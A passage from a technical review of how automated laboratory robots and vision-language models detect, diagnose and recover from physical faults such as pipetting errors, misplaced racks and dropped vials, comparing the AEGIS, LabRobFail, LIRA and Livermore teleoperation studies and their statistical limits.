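| No liquid drawn up | Red dye | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| No tip | Red dye | 5 of 5 | Not tested separately |

The water result matters most for ordinary work because many laboratory solutions are clear. The developers suggest photographing the plate from above after the run. They also cite the drop from 3 to 2 for the empty tip as a reason to keep the anomaly score, explaining that an empty tip looks normal after dispensing. The explanation makes sense, but a difference of one run in five could easily be chance.

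The robot took about 13 seconds to stop after a failed transfer. In the demonstration it discarded the tip after every well, which gave it time to stop before the next one. If a protocol used the same tip for several wells, the next well could be contaminated before the robot stopped. The monitor sends a message and waits for a person, so the test measures fault recognition but not repair.

### Eleven kinds of simulated failure

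Simulation allows far more trials because there are no spills or breakages to clean up. *LabRobFail* describes more than 20,000 simulated runs of over 70 laboratory tasks, such as pouring from a flask or closing a drying oven. The developers create faults by adding random errors to the position of the robot's hand or to its gripper commands, by changing physical properties such as friction and viscosity, or by skipping, reordering or substituting steps. They also generate successful runs under identical conditions, so a model can't identify the failures just by recognizing the scene.

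They trained a vision-language model on these runs and asked it about new ones:

| Question | Familiar settings | New objects and scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Did anything go wrong? | 90.8% | 71.0% |
| At which moment? | 77.2% | 41.4% |
| How severe is it? | 83.2% | 46.0% |
| Which type of failure is it? | 73.2% | 48.7% |
| Does the correction match the reference wording? (BLEU-4, from 0 to 1) | 0.74 | 0.33 |

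In new settings, the model's diagnosis worsened more than its detection. It still detected most failures, but it correctly identified when the task went wrong less than half the time. Without that information, a robot can't easily determine which step to undo. General-purpose models did much worse. GPT-5.4 scored 52% on the yes-or-no question in familiar settings, about what guessing would give if half the runs were failures. The developers had also used GPT-5.4 to write the answer key, but for that task it had access to the simulator's record of each fault.

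The correction score, BLEU-4, is the hardest to interpret. It measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference answer. An instruction to move left instead of right would score well if the rest of the sentence matched, and a good instruction in different words would score badly. The developers trained their model on corrections written to a fixed template, so some of its lead over general models comes from learning the template.

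A separate test came closer to testing recovery. The developers let the trained model supervise two robot-control programs and translated its corrections into simple movements. Success rates rose in all eight combinations of task and program, by 4 to 16 percentage points, or one to four more successes in 25 trials. If the unsupervised programs also had 25 trials per combination, total successes rose from 82 to 100 out of 200.

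The steady improvement suggests the supervision helped, although half the trials still failed. The paper doesn't report how many failures the supervisor tried to correct, so these figures don't give a recovery rate. All the training data was synthetic, and the developers expect a performance gap when the model is used in a real laboratory.

### When faults are rare

Test sets contain many faults because researchers need enough of them to count. A working laboratory has far fewer, and this changes what an alarm means. If a share *p* of operations is faulty, and a monitor flags a share *d* of the faulty ones and *f* of the good ones, the share of alarms that are real is

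*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The calculation assumes that 39 of 1,000 operations are faulty, based on the A-Lab's average exception rate of 3.9%. *LabRobFail* reports only overall accuracy, so the calculation also assumes that its model is equally accurate on good and bad runs.

| Monitor | Faults caught | Faults missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LabRobFail*, familiar settings | 35 | 4 | 88 | 29% |
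| *LabRobFail*, new objects and scenes | 28 | 11 | 279 | 9% |
| *AEGIS*, anomaly score alone | 25 | 14 | 577 | 4% |

Even the monitor with 91% accuracy would raise more than two false alarms for each correct one and would miss four faults. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would be 96.1% accurate.

Whether the false alarms are tolerable depends on the response they trigger. Xu and colleagues propose a general rule that a diagnostic check is worth running when its expected benefit outweighs the material, instrument time and attention it uses. In the simplest case, where a check reliably saves the experiment if the fault is real, following up an alarm from the first monitor is worthwhile if the loss from an undetected fault is more than about 3.5 times the resources the check uses. For the last monitor, the threshold is about 24 times. Taking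 another photograph easily meets that standard, but stopping a robot and calling someone in at night may not.

### Racks pushed out of place

In *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories*, Liverpool researchers Zhou, Veeramani and colleagues (2025) tested a system that can respond to some of the errors it detects. Each time a robot places a rack or sample plate, a camera takes a picture and a small vision-language model checks whether the object is in position. If it isn't, the model identifies which way it has shifted and whether the robot can fix it.

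The robot gives a shifted rack a small push in a preset direction, takes another picture and repeats this until the model classifies the position as correct. If the rack has rotated, the robot stops and signals for human help.

The researchers moved racks and plates out of place by hand 200 times. The system judged 195 of these cases (97.5%) correctly and failed on two diffraction plates and three racks for a nuclear magnetic resonance instrument. The paper also reports a figure of 97.9% from a separate set of test images. Wang and colleagues cite the 97.5% in their review and note that it measures inspection and reasoning, not physical recovery.

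Zhou and colleagues demonstrated the corrective push but don't report how often it worked. The 200 cases also don't provide a false-alarm rate, because the researchers displaced the object in every one. A false alarm could do some harm in this system, since the robot would push a correctly placed rack.

The original model identified the direction of a shift in only 25.5% of the test images. After the researchers trained it on pictures of their own equipment, it did so in 96.8%. As with the simulated failures, much of the performance came from training on the specific setting, so a laboratory with different racks would probably have to collect its own pictures.

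### People at the controls

Wu and colleagues, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, measured how well people could make physical repairs remotely. Six men with little experience of remote control steered the robot arm with a 3D mouse, a knob they could push, pull and twist, while watching through a camera on the arm's wrist. In 86 trials they finished an interrupted vial transfer, replaced a missing vial holder or picked up a dropped vial.

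The researchers compared two control schemes. In the coupled scheme, a knob controlled all six of the arm's independent motions. In the decoupled scheme, the knob controlled four, and separate keys tilted the hand in the other two directions. Separating the tilt controls helps because a slight accidental twist can jam a vial in a snug holder and trigger the robot's force limit.

| Measure | Coupled | Decoupled |
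|---|---|---|
| Successful trials, all faults | 70.5% | 80.4% |
| Successful trials, interrupted transfer | 71% | 86% |
| Average time to finish | – | 25.6 seconds less than coupled |

The time saving is better supported than the difference in overall success. The statistical test gave *p* = 0.031, the smallest value possible with six people, which means that all six were faster on average with the decoupled scheme. The times include only successful trials. The difference in overall success is about four trials in 43 and could easily be due to chance.

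Failures in this study were often new problems, such as a collision or an arm stretched too far. Even with the better scheme, about one attempt in five failed. That seems high for a procedure that would start after something had already gone wrong, although the participants were beginners and a laboratory would presumably train its operators.

In a second study, eight people steered the arm around obstacles to line up two markers. They did six trials without guidance and then six in which they tried to copy a demonstrated path. Average time fell from 77 seconds to 39 with one of the two demonstrated paths and 43 with the other. But everyone did the guided trials last, and all eight had already succeeded on their sixth unguided attempt. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that practice may explain part of the improvement and recommend varying the order of the trials in future studies.

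The paper doesn't give the order in which people used the two control schemes in the first study, so practice could have affected that comparison too.

### A repaired machine and a valid experiment

The tests cover different parts of error handling:

| Test | Recognizing the fault | Proposing a remedy | Physically restoring the setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AEGIS*, protocol check | Measured | Names the broken rule | Not tested |
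| *AEGIS*, camera | Measured | Not tested | Pauses the robot only |
| *AutoLabs* | Measured only together with the remedy | Measured against a correct protocol | Not tested |
| *LabRobFail* | Measured | Measured by wording | Measured indirectly, by task success |
| Zhou and colleagues | Measured | Measured as direction and whether the robot can fix it | Demonstrated without a success rate |
| Wu and colleagues | Mostly given to the operator | Mostly given to the operator | Measured |

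None of these studies tests whether the sample and later measurements were still usable afterwards. In the Livermore study, a trial succeeded if the operator put the vial in its holder without a collision or another robot fault. A real vial might have leaked or cooled while it lay on its side, and the trial would still have counted as a success.

Xu and colleagues ask for evaluations to report lost samples and recovery time, as well as missed faults and wrongly accepted results. Adding chemistry to the existing tests wouldn't be very difficult. Researchers could fill the vials with a solution of known concentration, stage the fault, let the person or robot repair it, and compare the solution with one from an undisturbed vial.

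### How closely planted faults match real ones

An overall detection rate depends on which faults the researchers chose to plant. The anomaly score in *AEGIS* caught 64% of all planted faults but only 17% of planted air bubbles, so a laboratory whose only problem was air bubbles could expect a rate closer to 17%. For this reason, Xu and colleagues want researchers to describe planted faults separately from ordinary equipment variation. A laboratory with a good operating log could then weight each fault type's detection rate by how often that fault occurs there.

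Tests tend to overrepresent faults that are easy to stage. Removing a tip or moving a rack is simple, but the *AEGIS* developers couldn't reliably produce a visible air bubble during a live run, so they tested bubbles only on recorded images. Staged faults may also be larger or tidier than natural ones. Zhou and colleagues couldn't compare their staged misplacements with natural ones because none occurred during testing, and their robot completed 600 transfers without a failure in a separate eight-hour trial. Their results therefore don't show whether the system would recognize the small shifts that a worn gripper might cause.

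The conditions around a fault also matter. In the live camera test, each run contained one planted fault, and the software first calibrated itself on six transfers that it treated as normal. A partly clogged pipette could spoil all six, and the software would then compare the rest of the run against faulty transfers. The Livermore operators likewise dealt with one simplified fault at a time and knew what they had to achieve.

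Planted faults also cover only the failures that somebody thought of. Simeon and colleagues note that they had not thought to create their own system's most important failure, which came from a repair loop running unattended over eleven hours. In a smaller example, two of the 11 *AEGIS* protocols that the developers had labeled correct contained real tip-reuse bugs, which they found only because the models kept rejecting those protocols.
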